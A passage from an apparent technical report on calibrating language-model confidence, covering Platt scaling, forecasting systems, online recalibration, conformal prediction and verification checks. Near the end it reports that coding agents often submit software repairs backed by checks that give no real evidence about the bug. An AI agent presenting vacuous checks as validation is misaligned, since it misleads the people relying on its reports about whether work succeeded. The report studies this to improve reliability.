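Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models the results of up to 16 experiments and asked for the probability that a further experiment would support a hypothesis, for example that a drug makes a certain gene more active in one type of cancer cell. The test had 2,000 hypotheses in each of three fields of biology. For each field, the team fitted a Platt curve on one half of the hypotheses and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves, so that no curve corrected the forecasts it was fitted on.

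| Before → after Platt scaling | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, answering at once | 0.310 → 0.060 | 0.334 → 0.232 | 0.661 → 0.658 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning first | 0.270 → 0.028 | 0.297 → 0.215 | 0.704 → 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.260 → 0.024 | 0.288 → 0.206 | 0.737 → 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.239 → 0.031 | 0.277 → 0.200 | 0.752 → 0.751 |

The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 5 to 11, measured with a version of ECE that smooths over neighboring forecasts instead of sorting them into bins. Before the correction, all four models had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, and afterward all four had better ones. AUROC changed by at most 0.003, and only because the two halves had slightly different curves.

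The models had mostly given probabilities that were too low. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that exactly half were true, although the original data were unbalanced. Part of the correction may therefore have adjusted their probabilities to this even split. If true hypotheses are rarer in a laboratory's daily work, the same curve would make forecasts there too high.

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) had four models estimate the chance that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would be completed. About 75% were. The Platt curve for each half of the data was again fitted to the other half.

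| Before → after Platt scaling | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.096 → 0.026 | 0.101 → 0.091 | 0.923 → 0.921 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.064 → 0.053 | 0.129 → 0.123 | 0.874 → 0.872 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.083 → 0.039 | 0.130 → 0.125 | 0.868 → 0.856 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.219 → 0.024 | 0.223 → 0.148 | 0.767 → 0.755 |

DeepSeek improved by far the most. Before the correction, it answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.185 that a constant forecast of 75% would have produced. The curve replaced those extremes with more moderate figures, but within each half it gave the same figure to every trial DeepSeek had rated 100, so it couldn't separate the doubtful trials from the safe ones.

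The small losses in AUROC come from the method of testing, which corrects each half of the data with the curve fitted to the other half. If one half happens to contain more completed trials, its curve is higher, and that curve is applied to the half with fewer. Combining the halves then lowers AUROC slightly. A deployed system with a single curve would not have this problem.

The other three models were already fairly well calibrated, so they had less room to improve. In a second version of the test, Fezzi removed the number of patients enrolled, because trials that stop early record fewer patients, which reveals the outcome. In this version, Platt scaling slightly worsened GPT-5.5's ECE, from 0.061 to 0.072, although its Brier score improved.

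These curves may also work only for trials covered in the models' training data. From a description without a name or registry number, the models could produce the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials, so the training data evidently included many of them. On trials that finished after GPT-5.5's training data ended, the models' AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.72. A curve fitted to trials a model has memorized would probably leave it overconfident about new ones.

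### Forecasts that need to be bolder

Discounting stated confidence is the wrong correction for a system that hedges. The AIA Forecaster (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) sends ten agents to search the news independently and forecast the same event. A supervisor agent looks into their disagreements, and a formula corrects the final forecast. On ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, the system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

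The uncorrected forecasts from Alur and colleagues' system stayed too close to 50%. In their example, an event with a true probability of 85% receives a forecast of 60%. They suspect that post-training on human preferences causes this. Averaging the agents' forecasts may add to the problem, since one dissenting agent pulls the average toward 50%.

The correction multiplies the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, which is the same as a temperature of 0.58. It turns 60% into 67%, 85% into 95% and 20% into 8%. The team took this number from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts instead of fitting it, to avoid tailoring the system to one benchmark. They compared it with fitted corrections on the average of the ten forecasts:

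| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on another benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1097 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on another benchmark | 0.1134 |

The preset number did almost as well as a curve fitted on the same benchmark, and better than one fitted on other data. A single forecast scored 0.1182. Correcting the average of ten forecasts improved the score more than averaging them had.

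Alur and colleagues warn that the correction helps only when a forecast is already on the right side of 50%. The requirement is stricter over many forecasts, where moving a forecast from p to p′ improves the average Brier score only if the events happen at a rate closer to p′ than to p. Changing 60% to 67%, for example, helps only if events rated 60% happen more than about 63% of the time. The same formula would make an overconfident system's forecasts worse. Dai and colleagues found that single models were overconfident on their forecasting questions, so an operator can't assume that every system is underconfident.

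The superforecasters' predictions improved with nearly the same correction. Their best multiplier was 1.72, and the AIA Forecaster still scored better after both were corrected.

### Corrections by type of question

A curve whose only input is the stated confidence gives every 90% the same corrected value. In the earlier chemistry and law example, a single curve would turn every 90% into 70%, which is too low for chemistry and too high for law. Within biology, Claude Opus 5's calibration error before correction was 0.08 on links between genes and traits and 0.33 on the effects of drugs, so it made sense to fit a separate curve for each field.

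Separate curves divide the marked answers into smaller and smaller groups. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses a compromise for a forecasting agent that draws on nine sources of questions. All sources share a slope and an intercept, and each source s has its own offset:

$$c' = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b + \delta_s\big)$$

The fitting procedure adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared offsets. The offset for a source with little data therefore stays near zero, and its correction comes mostly from the shared curve, while the correction for a source with many outcomes can differ more from that curve. The agent tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of statistical data. A simple statistical model forecast the DBnomics questions without the language model.

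The offset can change the order of forecasts from different sources because it adds information about the question. In the chemistry and law example, an offset of −2.2 for law would leave chemistry at 90% and lower law to 50%, so AUROC would rise. All the law answers would still have the same confidence.

The measured benefit for Murphy's agent is small. Tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear overall gain. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, ordinary Platt scaling raised a Brier-based score out of 100 by 0.72 points when the agent also saw market prices and by 1.48 when it didn't. The offsets increased these gains to 0.98 and 1.80. Even these gains may be overstated, because the same question could appear in both the fitting and the testing data with different dates.

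Dai and colleagues go further and let the correction read the question. Their calibrator is a small language model with one billion parameters that takes the question and another model's forecast and returns a new forecast. It learned from 7,824 past questions, with both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts as targets. They then tried it, along with the two simpler methods, on questions from the same platforms and on questions from the prediction market Kalshi, which none of the methods had seen in fitting. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

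| | ECE, same platforms | ECE, Kalshi | AUROC, same platforms | AUROC, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.661 | 0.651 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.661 | 0.651 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 | 0.662 | 0.651 |
| Calibrator that reads the question | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.686 | 0.658 |

Both simple curves improved calibration on the two familiar platforms but worsened it on Kalshi. If outcomes were more one-sided on the familiar platforms, the curves would have wrongly applied that imbalance to Kalshi. The larger calibrator did better than the curves on Kalshi and also improved the ranking, though only slightly there. Some of its gain may come from information it already had about the events. Without Qwen3-32B's forecast, it still reached an AUROC of 0.650 on the familiar platforms, nearly as high as Qwen3-32B's own 0.661.

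### Corrections with few labels from the new task

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, regard this failure to carry over as the main weakness of temperature scaling, since people use one language model for many unrelated tasks. They suggest that a single number may be too restrictive, that it may fit the quirks of one dataset, or that no one temperature may suit a given model everywhere. They propose retraining the model instead.

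Another option is to train the correction on many models and tasks in advance so that it can adapt to a new task from a handful of examples. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) does this for tasks in which a model sorts texts into categories. The prompt for such a task often includes labeled examples, such as ten messages marked "toxic" or "harmless". For each example, software records which label the model predicts before the true label appears in the prompt. A separate program called CalibFormer, with about 0.6 million parameters, uses the model's correct and incorrect predictions to estimate the chance that the model's answer on the new text is right.

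Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three models and ten tasks, then applied it unchanged to four other models and to new tasks. With randomly chosen examples in the prompt, the average ECEs were:

| | No correction | Best temperature fitted to the prompt's examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
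| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

A single temperature fitted to the same few examples gave most of the improvement. Isotonic regression did much worse, as one would expect with so little data. On the three open models, with 5 to 15 examples per prompt, its ECE was 0.111, compared with 0.054 for CalibFormer and 0.181 with no correction.

CalibFormer can slightly worsen calibration when a model is already well calibrated. On a set of Amazon reviews, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.049 to 0.054. CalibFormer also needs a fixed list of possible labels and the model's probability for each, so it doesn't apply to essays or open questions. It doesn't need a separate collection of marked answers, but someone still has to label the examples in the prompt.

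An operator with no labels can still use a preset multiplier or a calibrator trained elsewhere. The AIA Forecaster and the Kalshi test show that both can work, but without outcomes the operator cannot check whether they do.

### Has the model itself improved?

One objection to recalibration is that it corrects the stated confidence without changing the model. A model that output "90%" before the correction will still output "90%" after it, and will be no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Igoe and colleagues say that recalibration is no substitute for training because it needs true outcomes from the same field. That reason is weak on its own, since their training used 32,000 labeled hypotheses per field, far more than it takes to fit a curve with two parameters.

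Discrimination is a better reason to retrain. The best retrained model reached an AUROC of 0.820, against 0.752 for Claude Opus 5. With Platt scaling applied to both, their Brier scores were 0.171 and 0.200, a gap that no curve of this kind can close. On calibration, though, the formula did about as well as retraining. Recalibrated GPT-5.6 Sol had a calibration error of 0.024, compared with 0.017 and 0.021 for the two best retrained models, also after Platt scaling, a difference within the margin of error.

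When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of the three fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability, the calibration part of the Brier score. It kept almost none of the improvement in resolution, which measures how well the probabilities separate true hypotheses from false ones. So retraining didn't teach the model a general ability to spot false hypotheses. In a new field, it had mainly learned a better scale for its probabilities, which a correction formula also supplies.

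The usual reply to the objection is that people receive the output of the whole system. ForecastBench, for example, scores the AIA Forecaster on its corrected figures. The volunteers in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training experiment seem to have made a similar correction in their heads, and psychologists counted that as better calibration.

This reply is convincing when the confidence figure is the product, or when software uses it to decide which answers go to a human. It is weaker when the model writes "I am almost certain" in its answer and the display next to it shows 75%. It fails for an agent that acts on its own uncorrected judgment halfway through a task. The operator can partly fix this by making the agent state its confidence before a risky step, such as sending a payment, and having the software block the step if the corrected figure is too low. The correction curve must then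 be fitted to confidences stated at the same point in earlier tasks and to the outcomes of those steps.

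## Updating the correction as new outcomes arrive

A correction curve describes how a model's confidence related to its accuracy when the operator collected the outcomes. That relationship can change when users ask different questions, when the world changes or when the operator installs a new model. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a large online retailer that relied for years on an old, poorly calibrated sales forecast. The ordering team had learned to buy more than the forecast. When the retailer switched to a more accurate and well-calibrated forecast, it lost money until the team adjusted.

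Software can avoid this by refitting the correction as outcomes arrive, without changing the model's weights. Statisticians have worked out what this refitting can guarantee.

### What a forecaster with feedback should expect

Suppose a drawer contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. Someone draws a coin and forecasts 1,000 flips without seeing any results. The right probability of heads is 50% every time, but the coin will land heads about 800 or 200 times, so the forecaster can be sure in advance that the forecasts will be badly calibrated. A forecaster who sees each result would say 50% for the first flip, 68% after one head, and close to 80% or 20% after about ten flips.

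Kadane and Lichtenstein require outcomes to be independent for a forecaster to expect calibration without feedback. Flips of a coin with unknown bias don't meet this condition, because they all depend on the same bias. A forecaster who knows all earlier outcomes doesn't need independence and always expects to be calibrated. A deployed language model is like a forecaster who never sees the flips. Its mistakes are also related, since a model that is overconfident about one point of law is probably overconfident about the next.

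Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved a general theorem about forecasters who learn each day's outcome before making the next forecast. The forecaster must be coherent, meaning that the forecasts obey the laws of probability. Pick any endless series of days, such as those with a forecast near 30% or those that follow a rainy day, as long as the choice of each day doesn't depend on what happens on it. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of the first k chosen days on which it rained and π<sub>k</sub> is the average forecast for them, the forecaster must be certain that

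$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

The reason is that a gap the forecaster could foresee would be information, and a coherent forecaster would already have used it.

The theorem is about the forecaster's beliefs, which may be wrong. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane notes that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is also coherent. Dawid also found the awkward consequence that a coherent forecaster must dismiss all evidence of miscalibration, however strong. Recalibrating is incoherent because the original forecasts should already have taken the past record into account. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, report another mathematical result that casts doubt on recalibrating from calibration curves.

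The problem matters much less for machines. Dawid gives the example of a medical diagnosis program. Nobody regarded it as infallible, so its users can modify it without contradiction once its predictions conflict with reality. An operator who corrects a language model's confidence is in the same position.

### Calibration against any sequence of events

Dawid's forecaster could still have the wrong beliefs about the weather. No fixed rule for choosing forecasts can provide the stronger guarantee of calibration whatever the weather does. Suppose it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points. Oakes (1985) constructs a similar counterexample for any fixed rule.

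Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who randomizes can win this game against nature. For any small error ε, there is a randomized procedure with

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\ \sup_{\text{all sequences}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_x \frac{n_t(x)}{t}\,\lvert a_t(x) - x\rvert\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here n<sub>t</sub>(x) is the number of times the forecaster has announced x by day t, and a<sub>t</sub>(x) is the share of those days on which it rained. The quantity in brackets is the ECE with a separate group for each announced value. Whether it rains may depend on the procedure and the whole history, but not on the next random draw.

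Foster and Hart give a simple procedure for doing this. The forecaster uses a fixed list of figures, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a count of surplus rainy days for each:

$$G(x) = \text{rainy days} - x \cdot n(x)$$

If some figure has a surplus of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise the forecaster finds two neighboring figures, the lower with too many rainy days and the higher with too few, and picks one at random. The figure with the smaller error gets the higher chance:

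| Forecast | Days used | Rainy days expected | Rainy days seen | Surplus | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 10 | +2 | 1/3 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 9 | −1 | 2/3 |

If it rains, a 40% forecast adds to an existing error and a 50% forecast reduces one. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. With these chances of choosing each forecast, the two effects nearly cancel on average whether or not it rains. The remaining error is proportional to the gap between the two forecasts, so a finer list of possible forecasts makes it smaller.

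Foster and Hart call this procedure "backcasting" because each forecast only offsets errors in the past record. It uses no observations of current weather, so a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can become calibrated, much as a doctor can by giving every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy.

### Calibeating

A forecaster with real knowledge would lose the benefit of that knowledge by switching to the randomizing procedure. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) presents a simple way to gain calibration without losing expertise. Each time the forecaster states a probability, the method replaces it with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the forecaster stated that same probability. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast so far, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%.

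They call this "calibeating", because it beats the original Brier score by the amount lost to miscalibration, the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition. For a forecaster who uses m different figures, the result after t forecasts is

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{corrected}} \le \text{Brier}_{\text{original}} - \text{reliability} + m\,\frac{\ln t + 1}{t}$$

The last term is the error added by having to learn the averages along the way. The inequality holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, and the procedure needs no randomness. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) describes the same arrangement with a machine-learning model as the forecaster and a separate learner that processes its output.

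Learning the correction can add a lot of error at first. In the 100-answer example from the start of the report, the model used two figures and its reliability term was 0.0175. At that rate, the formula guarantees an improvement only after about 900 answers, which is the worst case. If the accuracy at each figure stayed steady, the corrected figures would typically score better than the originals after about 120 answers. With 11 figures instead of two, the worst case rises to about 6,100 answers.

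The guarantee compares the corrected forecasts with the best *fixed* set of replacements for the whole period. If a model's accuracy changes halfway through, every fixed set may perform poorly, and an average over all past outcomes will be slow to reflect the change.

### Letting old outcomes fade

One remedy is to give recent outcomes more weight. After each outcome z (1 for right, 0 for wrong), software can update its estimate of accuracy, a, by a fixed fraction α:

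$$a \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha z$$

Suppose a model has given 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and got 90% of them right, and then its accuracy drops to 60%. With α at 0.04, the two kinds of average would on average move as follows:

| Answers since the drop | Average of all outcomes | Fading average |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | 71% |
| 100 | 87% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 60% |

Adapting this quickly makes the fading average noisier. Even if accuracy then stayed at exactly 60%, the average would typically be off by about 7 percentage points through chance alone.

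*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) applies this to groups of language models that answer the same question. For each model, the software divides confidence into three bands and keeps running averages of accuracy and stated confidence in each band, giving recent outcomes more weight. It then multiplies each new confidence by the ratio of average accuracy to average stated confidence in its band. If a model has averaged 90% confidence and 60% accuracy in a band, the ratio is about 0.67, and a new 90% becomes about 60%. When a band has few outcomes, the software relies more on the model's record in its other bands, so a band with 25 outcomes gets a fifth of the weight.

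It might seem prudent to react faster to failures than to successes, but Armstrong shows that this biases the estimate. With separate rates for the two, the long-run estimate for a model with true accuracy θ is

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{right}}\,\theta}{\alpha_{\text{right}}\,\theta + \alpha_{\text{wrong}}(1-\theta)}$$

If the correction reacts twice as fast to failures as to successes, it will underestimate accuracy. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the estimate would be 67%, so the correction would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

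Armstrong compared the method with five other ways of updating a correction. All five received the same outcomes and kept what they had learned when the questions changed. After two switches between kinds of programming task, the method had a lower ECE than all five. After a switch between sets of factual questions, it had a lower ECE than four of them, and the comparison with the fifth was inconclusive.

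The corrections also helped choose between models. On one programming test, the models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate. When one model had solved a task and another had failed it, the more confident of the two was right less than half the time. A separate correction for each model can reverse such a ranking, which a single curve for all models cannot do. Weighting answers by corrected confidence picked a right answer more often than weighting them by uncorrected confidence on two of three programming tests, by 4.3 and 14.0 percentage points.

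When outcomes arrive slowly, it's safer to re-estimate fewer parameters. For example, a hospital might use a model to predict the risk of dying after an operation. If surgery improves, patients with a predicted risk of 10% might now die only 6% of the time. The hospital can keep the model and re-estimate only the intercept of a Platt curve, in this case lowering all log-odds by 0.55. That turns 10% into 6%, 30% into 20% and 5% into 3%. If the model also exaggerates the differences between patients, the hospital can re-estimate the slope too, which takes more data. Even re-estimating the intercept requires waiting for enough outcomes, because if the true risk were still 10%, six or fewer of 100 such patients would die about 12% of the time.

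### A forecasting system refitted in time order

In *When Do Language Models Add Value*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested a system that refits itself as results come in. It combines forecasts from four open language models with an outside forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. They replayed 4,974 yes-or-no questions in date order, and at each question the system could learn only from earlier questions whose answers were already available.

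With fewer than 150 such results, the system returns the outside forecast unchanged. Once it has 150, it fits a weight for each forecaster, first over all questions and then for each source of questions, such as a particular market. It blends the two sets of weights, and a source's own weights count for half once that source has 50 results. The system then corrects the combined forecast with isotonic regression, which it fits only to forecasts it made earlier, never to ones recomputed with later knowledge.

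| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best language model alone | 0.0946 |
| Outside forecast, recalibrated in date order | 0.0757 |
| Combined system | 0.0732 |

The combined system scored 3.35% better than the recalibrated outside forecast, although each language model alone scored worse than the outside forecast. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar, at 0.0023, but the margin of error included zero. Tiwari and colleagues recalibrated the outside forecast on the same schedule, so these figures measure what the language models contributed, not how much better refitting is than fitting once. The models made their forecasts after the events, though their training data ended at least 31 days before each forecast date.

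Tiwari and colleagues found that language models' track records predicted when a model would beat the outside forecast better than the models' stated confidence did. A measure based on track records had an AUROC of 0.681, while stated confidence scored between 0.463 and 0.501, no better than guessing.

### Conformal prediction

The methods so far adjust a probability. Conformal prediction instead produces a set of possible answers that should contain the true one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The standard version, as Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe it, works like this for a model that predicts a number:

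1. Take 99 cases the model was not trained on and record how far each prediction was from the truth.
2. Sort these errors and find the 90th smallest.
3. For a new case, include every value within that distance of the prediction.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90%, however bad the model is. A bad model simply gets wide ranges. For a permitted error rate α and n old cases, the guarantee is

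$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\text{truth in the set}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Mohri and Hashimoto's method, summarized in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026), applies this to language models. It splits a long answer into claims, scores each by how likely it is to be wrong, and deletes those that score above a threshold set using graded answers. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), adapt the scores to the prompt, since a single threshold can be too strict for some prompts and too lax for others.

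These guarantees assume that new cases resemble old ones. Gibbs and Candès drop that assumption by adjusting the error rate the system aims for after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here α is the error rate the operator wants, α<sub>t</sub> is the rate the system currently aims for, and miss<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the last set left out the truth and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the system reacts. With a desired rate of 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the first few steps might be:

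| Outcome | Rate aimed for next |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.1000 |
| Miss | 0.0955 |
| Hit | 0.0960 |
| Hit | 0.0965 |
| Miss | 0.0920 |

A miss lowers the rate, which widens the next set. It takes nine hits to undo one miss, so the rate settles only when one case in ten is a miss. After T cases, whatever the data,

$$\left|\text{share of misses} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

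With these settings the right-hand side is 181/T. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases, too loose to be useful, and 1.8 points after 10,000.

In a test on the volatility of share prices, the ordinary method's ranges failed badly in some periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive ranges kept covering close to 90% of the true values. (The four shares shown are those, out of 12, on which the ordinary method clearly failed. The adaptive method did well on all 12.)

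*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the adaptive guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the whole stream. A system could meet a 90% guarantee without knowing anything by listing every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answers the tenth time. The randomizing weather forecaster can likewise meet its guarantee without knowing anything about the weather.

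Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, use a related method to decide when a language model should reply "I don't know". The system shows an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold, which it keeps adjusting based on users' thumbs up or down. One click can give information about many thresholds. If a user rejects an answer with a confidence of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have let that mistake through. Using this information, the system provably brings the share of errors among the answers it shows toward a chosen limit, and any excess over that limit shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. Lee and colleagues report that the system kept the error share under control in tests with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1, even when the questions changed.

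### Where the outcomes come from

All of these methods need a person or program to mark the answers. Programming is the easiest case, because software can test the code within minutes. Forecasting questions resolve on a known date. For much everyday advice, like the chatbot's answer about the lease, the outcome never becomes known. Armstrong leaves answers with unknown outcomes out of the updates instead of counting them as failures. This avoids a false correction, but the correction then describes only the kinds of question that do resolve.

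Outcomes can take months to arrive even when their dates are known. Murphy tested a forecasting agent on questions including some that resolve after 7, 30 and 90 days. A correction for 90-day forecasts is always based on how the system performed at least three months ago, and the operator may have changed the model since. The software must also save the confidence it received with the original answer, as Armstrong's does, because asking again later could give a different figure.

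Delay can also bias the sample. Suppose 20 of 100 questions of the form "Will this happen within 90 days?" will turn out "yes". After 30 days, perhaps seven of the events have happened, but no question can have resolved as "no" yet. A correction fitted to these outcomes, all "yes", would push forecasts far too high. The operator can avoid this by waiting until the deadline before using any of the 100 questions.

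Selective feedback causes problems even when outcomes arrive without delay. Dawid's theorem fails if the choice of days depends on the outcome, since one could then pick only the dry ones. Users make this kind of choice when they report problems. Feedback is also missing when a system withholds answers, as it was for the models that declined paid coding jobs. When Lee and colleagues' system abstains, it gets no feedback on whether its answer would have been right.

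User approval raises a further problem, because users often can't tell whether an answer is correct. Steyvers and Peters suggest that people prefer answers that don't express uncertainty, so a confident mistake may get more approval than a hedged one. The guarantee that Lee and colleagues prove applies to whatever feedback the system receives. If that feedback is a thumbs up, the system limits the share of answers users reject, which may be well below the share that are wrong.

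The errors can go in either direction. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 800 are right:

| Source of the marks | Answers marked | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Users report on half the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones | 180 | 44% |
| Users rate everything, approving all the right answers and half the wrong ones | 1,000 | 90% |
| An expert checks 200 answers chosen at random | 200 | About 80% |

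The first source would lead the operator to cut the system's confidence drastically when it shouldn't. The second would make an overconfident model look perfectly calibrated, and collecting more ratings would make the operator surer of the wrong figure. The random check avoids these biases if it includes answers the system withheld. With 200 answers, its typical error is about 3 percentage points for the whole sample. If the operator divides those answers evenly among ten levels of confidence, the typical error is about 9 points for each level.

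## Checking answers against outside sources and other models

Checking individual answers can help separate right answers from wrong ones given with the same confidence. Software might run the code a model wrote, look up a fact it stated or have another model review its argument. If wrong answers fail the check more often than right ones, using the result to adjust confidence can improve discrimination as well as calibration. An expert who marks 200 random answers learns how often a system is right, but not whether a new answer is wrong. A correction formula has the same limit because it gives every answer at 90% confidence the same new figure.

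### How far a check should move confidence

Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to 1,000 answers and 700 of them are right. A check passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

| Result of the check | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 665 | 90 | 88% |
| Fail | 35 | 210 | 14% |

Confidence in an answer should therefore rise from 70% to 88% after a pass and drop to 14% after a fail. Bayes' rule gives the same figures for any starting confidence p:

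$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{result}\mid\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{result}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and a fail multiplies them by 0.05/0.70, or about 0.07. The intercept in Platt scaling also multiplies the odds, but by the same factor for every answer.

In this example the ECE is zero before and after the check, so it shows no improvement, but the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.11 and AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.83.

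The gain shrinks if the check makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose the check always passes some of the wrong answers, because it relies on the same misconception, and passes 30% of the others:

| Share of wrong answers the check always passes | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 14% | 0.83 |
| Half | 77% | 25% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 70% | 63% | 0.51 |

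Checks can also share errors with each other. If an answer passes two independent checks with the original error rates, confidence in it should be 96%, but confidence should stay at 88% if the second check only repeats the first.

These calculations require the check's error rates, which someone has to measure on answers already known to be right or wrong.

### Running code and tests

Running a program shows whether it gives the expected output on the cases tested. This is useful because a model's own confidence is a weak predictor of whether its code works. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) studied four small open models and found that none of 23 uncertainty measures reached an AUROC above 0.70.

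In practice, coding agents often write the tests themselves. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had agents write tests for 619 software problems, then ran them on 82,579 proposed fixes that the official tests had already classified as right or wrong. The last two columns below apply Bayes' rule to a fix that starts at 70% confidence, counting runs without a clear result as errors by the tests:

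| Author of the tests | Right fixes accepted | Wrong fixes rejected | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 91% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 87% | 43% |

A pass is about as informative as in the invented example, but a fail is much less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests reject half of all correct fixes, so a fix that fails them is still more likely right than wrong. One of its tests, for the web server Caddy, rejected a correct fix for not giving an error message when a certain setting was empty, though the problem description had not required one. Lu and colleagues had removed the problems that agents found easy to write tests for, so these error rates are probably higher than usual.

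Some of the checks an AI agent runs on a software repair can't detect the bug. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, took the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol had chosen while repairing software and reran them on the unrepaired code. Of the passing checks they could compare, 46.0% gave no valid evidence about the bug, usually because they also passed on the unrepaired code. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a fix with no better evidence than such checks. Telling the agent when a check also passed on the unrepaired code reduced these submissions by 7.8 percentage points more than a general reminder did, but had no detectable effect on how many repairs succeeded.

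Carefully built tests are more reliable. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 fixes that passed its tests but differed from the reference solution, and found that only four were wrong. But *UTBoost* (2025) found that in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that people had already screened for quality, 5.2% of the problems had tests that were too weak.

### Calculators and proof checkers

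A calculator can confirm that 17 × 24 is 408, but not that the problem called for multiplying those numbers. A proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it, almost never passes an invalid proof. A pass therefore justifies near-certainty about the statement as written in the checker's language, though that statement may differ from the question someone asked. A failure is weaker evidence about the statement, because a true statement can have a faulty proof.

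Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a tool that runs Python code with a search tool. They gave each to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong both with and without the tool:

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy, without → with tool | Confidence in wrong answers, without → with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Python | 12.2% → 4.4% | 0.968 → 0.915 |
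| Mixed mathematics (MATH-500) | Python | 63.4% → 48.6% | 0.971 → 0.913 |
| Questions typed into a search engine | Search | 15.5% → 34.3% | 0.879 → 0.901 |
| Questions needing several facts | Search | 18.7% → 22.4% | 0.859 → 0.911 |

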